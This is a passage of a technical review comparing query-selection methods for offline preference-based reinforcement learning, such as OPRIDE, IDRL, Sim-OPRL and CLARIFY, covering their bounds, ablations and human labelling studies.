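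This is a large saving from a small pool, so selection does not always need thousands of candidates. The setting was also favourable because both trajectories in a pair began from the same state, which makes a preference easier to interpret than one between unrelated clips. In addition, the starting answers came from controllers that already pursued the right goal but with different priorities.

Comparing 40 answers with 300 overstates the saving. After each new answer, El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained the controller twice from different starting points and kept the version with the shorter worst-case settling time. They acknowledge that in practice a person would have to compare the two versions. That would add one question per round, or 20 in total.

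### Earlier and related comparisons

Doubts about selection date back to its first use with neural networks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues switched to uniformly random queries and found that selection had hurt performance on some tasks. In a separate test, they also replaced the ensemble with a single network. Collecting all the answers at the start of training was much more harmful and led to poor policies. In their setting, asking about the agent's latest behaviour mattered more than finding pairs on which the ensemble disagreed.

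*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) similarly found that, for language models, queries selected by an ensemble did no better than random ones. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors, so it was a poor guide to which labels would help. The members differed only in the starting weights of their final layer, which may have left them too similar.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that picks the prompts where a language model's responses vary most, then the pairs of responses that the model rates furthest apart. The method gave negligible improvements over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that random pairs were already informative because the models had learned so much beforehand.

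The exception was a small model that sometimes collapsed during training. With random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average and varied greatly between runs, while with selected pairs it barely changed. In the maze results, the advantage of disagreement also seemed to come from avoiding a bad run. However, the two selection rules are nearly opposites, since the rule used here selects pairs that the model rates far apart, while the maze rule selects pairs on which several models disagree. The similarity is therefore only a reason to report the worst runs as well as the average.

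How much behaviour a person sees may matter more than which behaviour is selected. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers whose preferences conflict, compared uniform sampling with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Choosing uncertain pairs helped modestly, but with the number of queries fixed, showing more behaviour in each query helped much more. Like the earlier results on segment length, this applies when the number of answers is limited rather than viewing time.

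## Selecting queries for the policy instead of the reward

Selecting queries by uncertainty about the reward can use up the person's answers on behaviour that no good policy would choose. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between four actions. Two end the episode, and their rewards could be anything from −1 to 1. The other two earn a known reward of zero and lead to states with a high return. Reward models' predictions differ only for the first two actions, so selecting queries by disagreement would mean having the person compare those. The answer would make the reward model more accurate, but a good policy would avoid both actions whatever the person said.

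This may be one reason more accurate reward models did not reliably lead to better policies in the OPRL experiments. The alternative is to ask only about differences that could change which policy is best.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, raised the same objection earlier. In their example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The robot can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best one. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The difference in return between the routes is

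(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn.

Two ratings therefore settle the matter, while a method that wants an accurate reward everywhere would ask for all four.

Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), works as follows.

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. Each of these candidate policies would be the best one if its reward function were correct.
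2. Find the two candidate policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query whose answer is expected to give the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior and repeat.

If the uncertainty is Gaussian, step 3 means choosing the query that leaves the smallest variance in the difference between the routes' values. Suppose the foods' values are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference then has a variance of 2. Rating the apple exactly lowers this to 1, while rating the cherry exactly doesn't change it.

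Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but decided against it because computing a probability for every possible policy would take too much computation, and because it does not matter which of two policies is better if their returns are nearly equal.

IDRL was tested on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of their behaviour, and each method received 20 ratings. With IDRL, the final policy fell short of the best return by 2.4 for a swimming robot and 2.2 for a four-legged one. The shortfalls were 11.8 and 15 with random queries, and slightly larger, at 13.3 and 17.2, when queries were selected by information gain about the reward. IDRL first queried clips near the starting position, then moved on to other parts of the corridor as the policy improved. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate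 overall, which is consistent with the objection.

The results were less clear when the answers were comparisons, as in OPRL. On eight standard simulated control tasks with 1,400 computed comparisons each, IDRL learned faster than random selection on average but did worse on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. Each run also took about 80 hours instead of 20, because IDRL kept training three extra candidate policies. IDRL ran those policies in the environment to produce clips, which an offline method can't do.

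### Value differences in OPRIDE

OPRIDE applies the same idea to recorded segments.

1. Train several reward models on the answers so far.
2. Label the recordings with each reward model, and use each set of labels to train a value function with IQL.
3. Score pairs of segments by how differently the value functions compare them.
4. Ask the person about the pair with the highest score, and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

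Let V₁(A) and V₂(A) be the values that two value functions give to segment A. The score for segments A and B is

score = |(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

Yang and colleagues call this a difference of value differences. Suppose the first value function gives A a value of 8 and B a value of 3, while the second gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 7. The score is |(8 − 2) − (3 − 7)| = 10. The first function puts A 5 above B and the second puts B 5 above A, so the person's answer would be evidence for one function and against the other.

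Now suppose A again has the values 8 and 2, but B has 9 and 3. The score is |6 − 6| = 0. The value functions still differ by 6 on each segment, but both give B a value 1 higher than A, so they predict the same answer. Comparing A and B therefore cannot show which value function is right, just as comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward.

Using values instead of rewards solves the problem in the four-action example, because a state's value depends only on the best action available there. If the high-return states are worth 10, every value function gives the starting state a value of about 10, whatever its reward model predicts for the two actions that end the episode. Disagreement about those two actions therefore no longer affects the score.

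However, the rule can select queries about poor behaviour because it searches the whole dataset for the largest score. Suppose the best recorded segments are worth 50 according to both value functions, while two poor segments have the values (8, 2) and (3, 7). The rule selects the two poor segments, even though neither leads to anything worth 50. IDRL avoids this by comparing only policies that might be best.

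A high score also doesn't guarantee an informative answer. If the two value functions give A values of 20 and 10, and both give B a value of 5, the score is again 10, but A has the higher value under both, by 15 and by 5. If the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these values in place of partial returns, the answer provides about 0.003 bits about which value function is right, compared with 0.94 bits in the first example. Yang and colleagues argue that maximising their score is equivalent to maximising information gain, but the inequality they cite is a weaker statement. It only limits how far the value functions can differ after a given amount of information.

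The values also include rewards that come after the segment ends. Two value functions may therefore assign different values to a segment because of events the person never sees. The person's answer is then useful only if they consider what would happen after the segment, as the participants in the delivery-van study partly did.

### A guarantee for a stricter version

Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different version of OPRIDE, which does confine queries to good behaviour. This version keeps every return function that fits the answers well enough and finds the best policy under each one. It then picks the two policies whose values vary most across these return functions, runs them, and asks the person to compare the resulting trajectories. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) had already used optimistic planning to choose exploratory policies for online learning.

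Leaving out constants, the expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

√(C† L₁ / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κ d L₂ / (K(1 − γ))).

Here N is the size of the dataset, K is the number of answers and γ is the discount factor. C† is large if the dataset covers the optimal policy's behaviour poorly, κ describes how flat the preference curve becomes, and L₁ and L₂ grow only slowly. The Eluder dimension d measures how many comparisons can each reveal something the earlier ones did not. More answers shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

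The bound assumes that the selected policies can be run to produce new trajectories. For recorded trajectories, the paper adds a third term, √(C L₃ / (N(1 − γ))), and omits the proof as standard. C is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the dataset. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, C is at least 100.

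The theorem does not show that selecting by value beats selecting by reward. Yang and colleagues say that fewer answers should be enough because optimal value functions often form a much simpler class than reward functions. But the d in their bound belongs to the differences between returns, not to the optimal value functions, so the bound doesn't reflect that simplicity.

### A smaller discount where values are uncertain

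After the last answer, OPRIDE averages the reward models, labels the dataset and trains the final policy. In each training batch, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of transitions whose estimated values vary most across the ensemble.

If the next state has an estimated value of 20, it normally contributes 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 to the value of the current action. With the lower discount factor, it contributes only 14, so the policy becomes less likely to choose actions for a high return that only one reward model predicts.

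The rule is pessimistic only if values are positive. A next state with value −20 would contribute −14 instead of −19.8, so the rule would make an uncertain action look better. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. Anyone using the rule with learned rewards has to check their sign, because comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the reward's additive constant.

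The discount factor and the share of transitions that get the lower discount matter a lot on some tasks. When a simulated robot arm had to pick an object from a bin, the final score was 93.3 with a discount factor of 0.7, but 72.1 with 0.5 and 70.9 with 0.95. Applying the lower discount to 10% of transitions instead of 30% gave 71.4, and applying it to 50% gave 73.2. The chosen settings scored best on all four tasks in this test, but finding them required the true reward.

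### How much the selection rule contributes

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on ten Meta-World tasks, with 10 answers per task and five training runs. They report an average score of 65.3 for OPRIDE, compared with 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for OPRL, but the ten OPRIDE scores in their table average 67.3. Across the 24 tasks in their appendix, the averages are 61.3 for OPRIDE, 52.5 for IDRL and 32.9 for OPRL. OPRL beat OPRIDE on two of the 24, pulling a lever (63.2 against 51.8) and unlocking a door (79.2 against 71.0). OPRIDE's lead over IDRL was smaller, at 56.8 against 52.8, in the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze.

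The comparison with OPRL is not a fair test of selecting queries by disagreement, because OPRL selected only three of its 10 queries. According to the appendix, it started each of its seven reward models with one random query and then ran three rounds of selection. OPRIDE selected all 10 of its queries, although its first choice was close to arbitrary because it had no answers yet.

An ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues kept the discount rule and changed only the query selection method. The last column of the table shows IDRL's scores on the same tasks, taken from their main comparison.

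| Task | Discount rule, random queries | Discount rule, disagreement | OPRIDE | IDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 84.7 |
| Button-press-wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 69.0 |
| Door-close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 78.1 |
| Faucet-close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 | 61.5 |
| Peg-insert-side | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 | 73.0 |
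| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 72.8 |

Selecting queries by value differences raised the average by 25.4 points over random queries, while selecting by disagreement lowered it by 1.3. About two thirds of the gain came from peg insertion and sweeping, and button pressing improved by only 0.5 points.

The discount rule also helped. With random queries, it raised the average on these tasks by about 12 points, from 45.8. That gain is slightly larger than OPRIDE's 10.7-point lead over IDRL, which has no such rule, so the results don't show that OPRIDE selects better queries than IDRL. They do suggest that selecting queries for the policy helps, because IDRL beat random queries by a wide margin even without the discount rule that the random queries had. The two methods also used different reward models, which may account for some of the difference.

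The ablation doesn't test value-based selection with an ordinary discount factor, so we can't tell how well OPRIDE's queries would do on their own, or whether its queries and its discounting help each other.

Two further comparisons in the appendix add less than they seem to. The first is between value differences and "reward differences", but the scores for reward differences are identical to those for disagreement in the table above. The second is between lowering the discount factor, which scored 78.5 on sweeping, and penalising uncertain rewards, which scored 8.0. The scores for penalised rewards are identical to those of an earlier run with random queries, so the query selection method differs as well. When both used random queries, lowering the discount factor averaged 58.1 and penalising rewards averaged 46.6.

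### Asking about simulated behaviour

OPRIDE's queries can only use recorded behaviour, and a dataset may contain no complete example of what a good policy would do. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposes using simulated trajectories instead. Its method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the recordings and never acts in the real environment.

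1. Train an ensemble of transition models on the recordings. Each one predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train an ensemble of reward models on the answers so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that would do best in the learned environment, after subtracting a penalty wherever the transition models disagree.
4. Simulate several trajectories, called rollouts, from each of these policies.
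5. Ask the person to compare the two rollouts for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then train a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both rewards and transitions.

When choosing queries, Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about transitions. A policy is worth asking about if at least one plausible reward function makes it the best, but the method avoids places where the transition models disagree. It treats the two differently because the person's answers can settle what is desirable but can't show what would happen after an action that is missing from the recordings. In a small test environment, Pace and colleagues found that removing either the optimism or the pessimism made results worse.

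### Coverage of transitions and of preferences

Pace and colleagues prove bounds on how far the final policy falls short of the optimal one. Write N_o for the number of recorded transitions and N_p for the number of answers. The bounds are

OPRL: shortfall ≤ ε_T + 2ακC_R √(L_R / N_p),

Sim-OPRL: shortfall ≤ ε_T + 2κ √(L_R / N_p),

where ε_T = H R_max C_T √(L_T / N_o).

H is the number of steps in an episode, and R_max is the largest possible return. L_R and L_T depend on how complex the reward and transition models are and on how certain the guarantee should be. The first term, ε_T, comes from errors in the learned environment and is the same for both methods. The second term comes from errors in the reward.

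C_T measures how well the recordings cover the transitions that occur under the optimal policy. It compares a transition model's average error on the optimal policy's behaviour with its typical error on the recordings, and takes the worst case over all candidate models. It can't exceed the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in a state and how often that state and action appear together in the recordings.

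C_R is the corresponding measure for preferences. Its numerator is the average uncertainty about the person's answer when one trajectory comes from the optimal policy and the other from a reference set. Its denominator is the average uncertainty when both trajectories come from the dataset. If these are 0.4 and 0.1, C_R is 4. The reward model would then have learned about the recorded behaviour from the answers, but would be much less certain about the optimal policy's behaviour.

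The factor α reflects how much selecting uncertain pairs helps, with lower values meaning a larger benefit. It equals 1 for random selection. If random pairs have an average uncertainty of 0.1 and selected pairs have 0.2, α is 0.5, which halves the reward term. Since this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, selecting uncertain pairs would give the same guarantee as random selection with a quarter as many answers.

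C_R disappears from the second bound because of how Sim-OPRL chooses its rollouts. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, then the best policy in the learned environment is one of the candidate policies. Sim-OPRL asks about the two candidates with the greatest uncertainty between them. Uncertainty about the best policy can't exceed this maximum, so the ratio that defines C_R is at most 1.

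The proof assumes that selected pairs are at least as uncertain as random ones. This is true when the method selects them, but the answers then reduce the uncertainty about those pairs. By the end, they could be less uncertain than random pairs, and α could be greater than 1. In practice, selecting by uncertainty has sometimes done worse than random selection, as in the OPRL experiments with dropout.

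### How large the preference term can be

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) introduce a separate coverage condition for preferences. They allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, and prove that learning from preferences can then require more coverage than learning from a reward at every step.

The gap can be large. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and each step offers two actions that lead to the same next state. The recorded policy picks at random, while the optimal policy always picks the first action. At any step, the optimal action is only twice as common under the optimal policy as in the recordings. But the chance that a recorded episode follows the complete optimal trajectory is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

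This does not mean that OPRL needs millions of recordings. Its reward model adds up rewards for single steps, so it can learn about the first action at each step from many different trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound for this case. If rewards add up over the steps, a suitable algorithm has a shortfall of order

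H² √(C_sa / n),

apart from constants that depend on the preference model. Here n is the number of labelled examples, and C_sa is the largest step-by-step ratio, which is 2 in the example. Their result assumes that the chosen classes of reward and value functions are rich enough, and it doesn't involve selecting queries. It shows that a large C_R reflects a weakness of one particular bound as well as a real difficulty. Sim-OPRL's theoretical advantage over OPRL may therefore be smaller than the two bounds suggest.

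All these bounds are also too large to predict how many answers a real task needs. The factor κ, the inverse of the preference curve's smallest slope, is about 22,000 if returns can differ by 10.

### How many answers Sim-OPRL saved

Pace and colleagues counted the answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimal policy on a 0-to-100 scale. They ran each experiment six times and computed the answers from the true reward. The last column shows their adaptation of Chen and colleagues' online method, which could act in the real environment.

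| Environment | OPRL, random | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed the fewest answers of the offline methods in every environment. It needed 23% to 30% fewer than selecting uncertain recorded pairs in three environments, and far fewer in the other two. In the sepsis simulation, a policy decides when to give patients antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that act on blood pressure, and the only reward depends on whether the patient survives. The methods received answers in batches of 100 in this simulation, so the counts of answers needed are fairly coarse.

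The Star MDP is a five-state environment built to show the difference. Its recordings contain only trajectories through states 0, 1 and 3 and through states 3, 1 and 2. When a person compares one of each,

(r₀ + r₁ + r₃) − (r₃ + r₁ + r₂) = r₀ − r₂.

A good policy has to avoid state 3, which has a negative reward, but this reward cancels out when comparing the recorded trajectories. Sim-OPRL can combine the recordings in its learned model and query a preference between the trajectories 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3. Their rewards differ by r₂ − r₃, which determines whether the policy should go to state 2 or state 3.

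However, the reduction from 30 answers to 4 depends on showing whole trajectories. The original OPRL cuts recordings into segments. Two-step segments would include one through states 1 and 2 and another through states 1 and 3, and comparing them also gives r₂ − r₃ without simulation.

Pace and colleagues also limited OPRL's search to 45 pairs per query to save computation. Sim-OPRL simulated 10 rollouts from each of five policies, which gives about 1,000 pairs of rollouts from different policies. A wider search of the recordings might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

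Even with this small search, selecting uncertain recorded pairs needed about a third fewer answers than random selection in the three middle environments. Disagreement did worse in the OPRIDE ablation, where it gave no benefit with 10 answers, possibly because the models here had more answers to learn from before their uncertainty had to be useful.

### Training time and synthetic clips

Selecting for the policy takes more computation between queries. OPRL retrains only its reward models after each answer, and even that was too slow for its pilot study. OPRIDE also retrains its value functions, with 10,000 × c training steps for the c-th query. If each round starts from scratch, the total is 550,000 steps for 10 queries and about 50 million for 100.

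Yang and colleagues limit the computation by using only two reward models, which share every layer except the last. Training the reward models and the final policy takes about an hour per task on one graphics card, and only slightly longer with ten reward models. But models that share most of their layers can make the same errors, a problem shared by dropout in the last layer. Making several queries per round would shorten the wait, but the queries might repeat each other.

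Sim-OPRL has to find a new policy for each of its reward models in every round. On HalfCheetah, Pace and colleagues limited the computation by continuing from the previous round's policies and training them for only 20 steps. The policies that generate the queries may therefore be far from optimal for their reward models, but the guarantee assumes that they are exactly optimal.

Simulated rollouts also contain the transition model's mistakes, which compound, so a long rollout may show a robot moving in a way that no real robot could. The person's judgement of such a clip may still be correct, but it trains the reward model on states that the policy will never reach. The penalty in step 3 reduces this problem only where the transition models' predictions differ, so it does not penalize errors they all share.

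A program can read the reward of a simulated state directly, but a person needs something to watch. For HalfCheetah, software can draw the robot from the 17 numbers that describe it. If the dataset consists of camera recordings, simulating trajectories would require a model that generates convincing video, while OPRL and OPRIDE only have to replay the recordings. This may matter less in medicine, because a clinician reads a patient's course as a table of measurements. Pace and colleagues point out that synthetic patients could even be an advantage there, since hospitals restrict who may see real records.

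## Selecting queries that people can answer

An algorithm can rate a query as informative even though no person could answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the person's favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, so a correct answer would provide one bit of information. But a person watching the two movements can't see the difference and has to guess.

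### Why disagreement leads to near-ties

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) prove in *S-EPOA* that reward models disagree more as the difference in return between two segments shrinks. They assume that each model estimates a segment's return correctly apart from a random error, with errors that are independent and equally large for every segment. These errors rarely change which segment a model ranks higher when one is much better, but they determine the ranking when the two are nearly equal, so the models disagree more often.

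Suppose the models' estimates of the difference scatter around the true difference with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difference is 2, about 98% of the models rank the better segment higher and the disagreement score is 0.02. If the true difference is 0, the models split evenly between the two segments and the score reaches its maximum of 0.25.

Segments with similar returns don't have to look alike. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person may clearly see that two clips differ and still have no preference, because they are equally good or equally bad. When two clips do look alike, each model's errors on them are no longer independent, since a network gives nearly the same reward to nearly the same states. Every model then predicts a near-tie, but the pair can still get the highest disagreement score.

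### How often people err or skip

Mu and colleagues tested how well people judge pairs of clips with similar returns by watching 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and answering 60 queries for each of several differences in return. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *CLARIFY*, in which the labellers could skip a pair. For a robot arm turning a dial or hammering a nail, the two clips differed in return by 300, 100 or 10. For a walking robot, they differed by 30, 10 or 1. With larger differences, the labellers skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes on the rest.

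In both studies the labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks and followed instructions modelled on the hidden reward. For hammering, they compared the hammer's position first, then the grip, then the hammer's orientation. These tests therefore measure how well a practised viewer can see a difference in reward. Someone without such instructions would probably agree with the benchmark less often.

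The mistakes also occurred at larger differences than the plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts. At a difference of 10, the formula gives the better clip a more than 99.99% chance of being chosen, yet accuracy still improved at larger differences. Multiplying all the rewards by a small constant corrects this, but requires estimating that constant from the person's answers.

### When information gain is enough

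Information gain already penalises near-ties, so the comparison of 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second would score close to zero.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues had used to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. If P is the average predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip, then

volume removal = 1 − P² − (1 − P)².

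The score is highest when P is 0.5, so two identical clips get the maximum score. In practice, the search often stops at a better query than a pair of identical clips because it fails to find the maximum.

In a user study, 15 people judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects, and 12 people judged a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information gain queries as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those queries.

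The study did not include random queries. In a separate experiment with simulated users, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random selection. The study is therefore good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence that information gain makes queries easier to answer than random selection does.

Choosing queries by information gain can also fail if the computer has the wrong model of the person's mistakes, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One predicts that clip A is better by 3, and the other that clip B is better by 3. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, the person will pick the better clip 95% of the time, and the answer will provide about 0.7 bits of information. If the person is only a tenth as sensitive to differences in reward as the formula assumes, they will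 pick the better clip 57% of the time, and the answer will provide about 0.02 bits.

A wrong model of how people answer does more damage after the answer arrives. The computer raises the probability of the reward function that matches the answer to 95%, but that function is wrong 43% of the time. The formula also assumes that mistakes depend only on the difference in return, but they can depend on what the video shows too. A robot hand might earn most of its reward for gripping gently, which may not be visible.

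One way to reduce guessing is to let the person answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a constant δ for the smallest difference the person can perceive, so that

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))).

If δ is 1 and the clips are equally good, the person says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. If clip A is better by 3, the person picks A 88% of the time, picks B 2% of the time and says "about equal" 10% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they could say "about equal". The computer can estimate δ for each person along with the reward.

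### Allowing for skipped queries

A person who skips a pair provides no preference, so the expected information from a query is the chance of getting an answer multiplied by the information in that answer. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this product as its acquisition score. Its labeller is a vision-language model that often gives no preference between similar images. A small network, trained on earlier refusals, predicts whether the model will answer.

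Vision-language models had similar difficulty to people. Wu and colleagues tested five models on pairs of images from a recording of a robot opening a drawer. When the images were one to five frames apart, the models declined to answer for 61% of pairs, and only 61% of the answers they gave were right. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, they declined for 12% of pairs, and 99% of their answers were right.

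On the drawer task, a robot needed 960 queries to reach a 30% success rate when they were selected with this score, compared with 1,640 for an earlier method that selects queries at random. The labeller declined 30% of the queries selected with the score and 56% of those selected at random, which left 676 and 729 usable answers. The number of queries fell by 41%, but usable answers fell by only 7%. Most of the saving therefore came from avoiding refusals, and each usable answer contributed only slightly more to training.

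### CLARIFY

OPRL has no way to predict which pairs a person will skip. CLARIFY adds one to an otherwise similar offline method:

1. Ask the person about 50 random pairs. For each pair, the person chooses a clip or skips.
2. Train an encoder, a network that turns a segment into a list of 16 numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of two segments should be far apart if a person can easily say which segment is better.
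3. Draw candidate pairs from the dataset and discard most of those whose embeddings are too close together.
4. Among the pairs that remain, ask about those with the most disagreement between three reward models.
5. Retrain the encoder and the reward models, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Two losses shape the embedding. The ambiguity loss uses only whether the person answered:

ambiguity loss = average distance within skipped pairs − average distance within answered pairs.

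Minimising this loss moves the embeddings of the two segments closer together if the person skipped the pair and further apart if they answered. But the loss does not depend on which segment the person preferred, and the encoder can memorise the answers when there are few of them.

The quadrilateral loss uses the preferences. Suppose the person preferred A to B in one query and C to D in another. If d is the distance between two embeddings, then

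quadrilateral loss = d(A, C) + d(B, D) − d(A, D) − d(C, B).

Minimising this loss gathers the preferred segments in one region and the rejected segments in another. For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with the preferred segments A and C at 1 and 0.9, and the rejected segments B and D at 0 and 0.1. The loss is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.6. If C and D swap places, the loss rises to 1.6. Any two answers can form such a group of four segments, so 100 answers provide 4,950 training examples.

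Mu and colleagues prove that minimising the ambiguity loss places the segments in every answered pair further apart than those in every skipped pair, but they assume that the encoder can adjust the distance within one pair without affecting any other. The proof covers only the kinds of pairs in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that the encoder will recognise a new kind of ambiguous pair.

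Step 3 uses rejection sampling, which keeps each candidate with a probability that depends on its embedding distance. The method sorts past queries into bands by distance and finds the share the person answered in each band. It then calculates two weights for each band. The first is the answered share minus the skipped share, or zero if that is negative, and the second is the answered share divided by the skipped share. The method rescales each set of weights to add up to 1, then averages the two sets.

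For example, suppose the person answered 40%, 60% and 90% of the queries in three bands. The final weights are about 0.03, 0.17 and 0.80, so the method is about 27 times as likely to keep a candidate from the clearest band as one from the least clear band. It still keeps some candidates from every band.

### What CLARIFY gained

Mu and colleagues first tested CLARIFY with a program that skips a pair of segments when their partial returns differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is half the average reward per step, multiplied by the number of steps in a segment. With an average reward of 2 per step and segments of 50 steps, the program skips any pair whose partial returns differ by less than 50. The table shows the share of queries that the program answered.

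| Task | Plain reward model | OPRL, disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 46.95% | 31.67% | 76.33% |
| Hammering | 50.33% | 12.67% | 62.67% |
| Sweeping | 36.67% | 25.60% | 68.67% |
| Walking | 36.28% | 15.64% | 46.86% |

Selecting by disagreement produced the fewest answerable queries on every task. On hammering, 1,000 queries selected by disagreement would produce about 127 answers at these rates, compared with 503 using the plain reward model and 627 using CLARIFY.

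CLARIFY's policies scored higher than OPRL's on all nine tasks in the main comparison, including 77.5 against 57.3 on turning a dial and 26.8 against 14.8 on hammering. With a stricter program that skipped more pairs, CLARIFY led on eight of the nine. The paper reports conflicting policy scores for the plain reward model on the dial task with the same number of queries, 14.5 in one place and 57.3 in another, so a comparison with that baseline would be unreliable.

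Both losses seem to contribute. On the sweeping task, the policy scored 40.0 with neither loss, 52.8 with the ambiguity loss alone, 62.2 with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68.0 with both. The quadrilateral loss, which does not use skipped queries, gave the larger gain. But Mu and colleagues describe the version with neither loss as similar to OPRL, which scored 61.0 on this task in their main comparison. The embedding's benefit could therefore be 28 points or only 7.

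The program also discards information that a person could provide. A skipped pair suggests that its two segments have similar returns. LiRE, another method in the comparison, normally learns from such pairs by treating them as ties, but here it had to leave them out.

### CLARIFY with human answers

In the human test, labellers compared clips of the walking robot, with 100 labels per run and three runs per method.

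| | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the labellers answered | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 66.7% | 87.1% |
| Return of the final policy | 265.9 | 420.8 |

At these rates, 100 queries selected by disagreement produce about 36 correct and 18 wrong answers, while 100 selected by CLARIFY produce about 55 correct and 8 wrong ones. The improvement in accuracy matters more than the reduction in skipping, because a wrong answer trains the reward model on an incorrect preference.

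On the walking task, the program answered only 15.6% of the queries that OPRL selected, while people answered 53.3% and got a third of those wrong. People seem to have guessed in many cases where the program would have skipped. Simulations that skip every close pair may therefore overstate how many queries go unanswered and understate how many answers are wrong.

This is the clearest evidence that making queries easier helps when people answer them, especially since selection brought no benefit in OPRL's six-person study. But it comes from one task and three runs, with the researchers as labellers. The policy also scored far below the 830 achieved by training on the true reward.

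### Choosing clips that show different behaviour

Other methods predict which pairs are easy without an embedding trained on skipped queries. S-EPOA first has the agent practise a range of skills, such as different ways of moving, without any reward. It estimates the return of each skill under the current reward model, then compares segments produced by different skills:

score = (1 + difference in estimated return) × (1 + disagreement),

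with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In simulation, this raised the share of pairs that differed enough to judge from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged robot, but only from 25% to 29% for a running four-legged one.

Adding 1 to each term lets a pair score 2 even when its difference or disagreement is zero, as long as the other is at its maximum. In the first case, a person may be unable to judge the pair, and in the second, the models already agree about it. The score Wu and colleagues use avoids this because it is zero whenever either factor is zero.

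*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of clips by movement alone. A clip in which a robot arm hardly moves can have a high uncertainty score but give a person little to judge. *SENIOR* estimates how tightly the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each clip and keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and selects pairs whose directions differ.

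This rule needs no answers, so an offline method could apply it to recorded clips starting with the first query. But it has two weaknesses. Principal component analysis, which finds the main direction, assigns that direction's sign arbitrarily, so unless the software corrects for this, the rule can't reliably distinguish opening a door from closing it. The rule also rejects clips in which keeping still is the right behaviour, such as holding an object at its target.

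On six robot-arm tasks, SENIOR raised the average success rate of one existing method from 54% to 97%, but part of the gain came from a new way of exploring the environment. A program answered the queries without mistakes, so these results don't show whether people find the selected pairs easier to compare. Performance dropped sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, so easier queries could help by reducing wrong answers.

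Kadokawa and colleagues go further by training new policies partly to behave in ways that people can tell apart. They note that selecting pairs from a fixed dataset assumes the dataset already contains some that are easy to compare.

### Telling people what to look at

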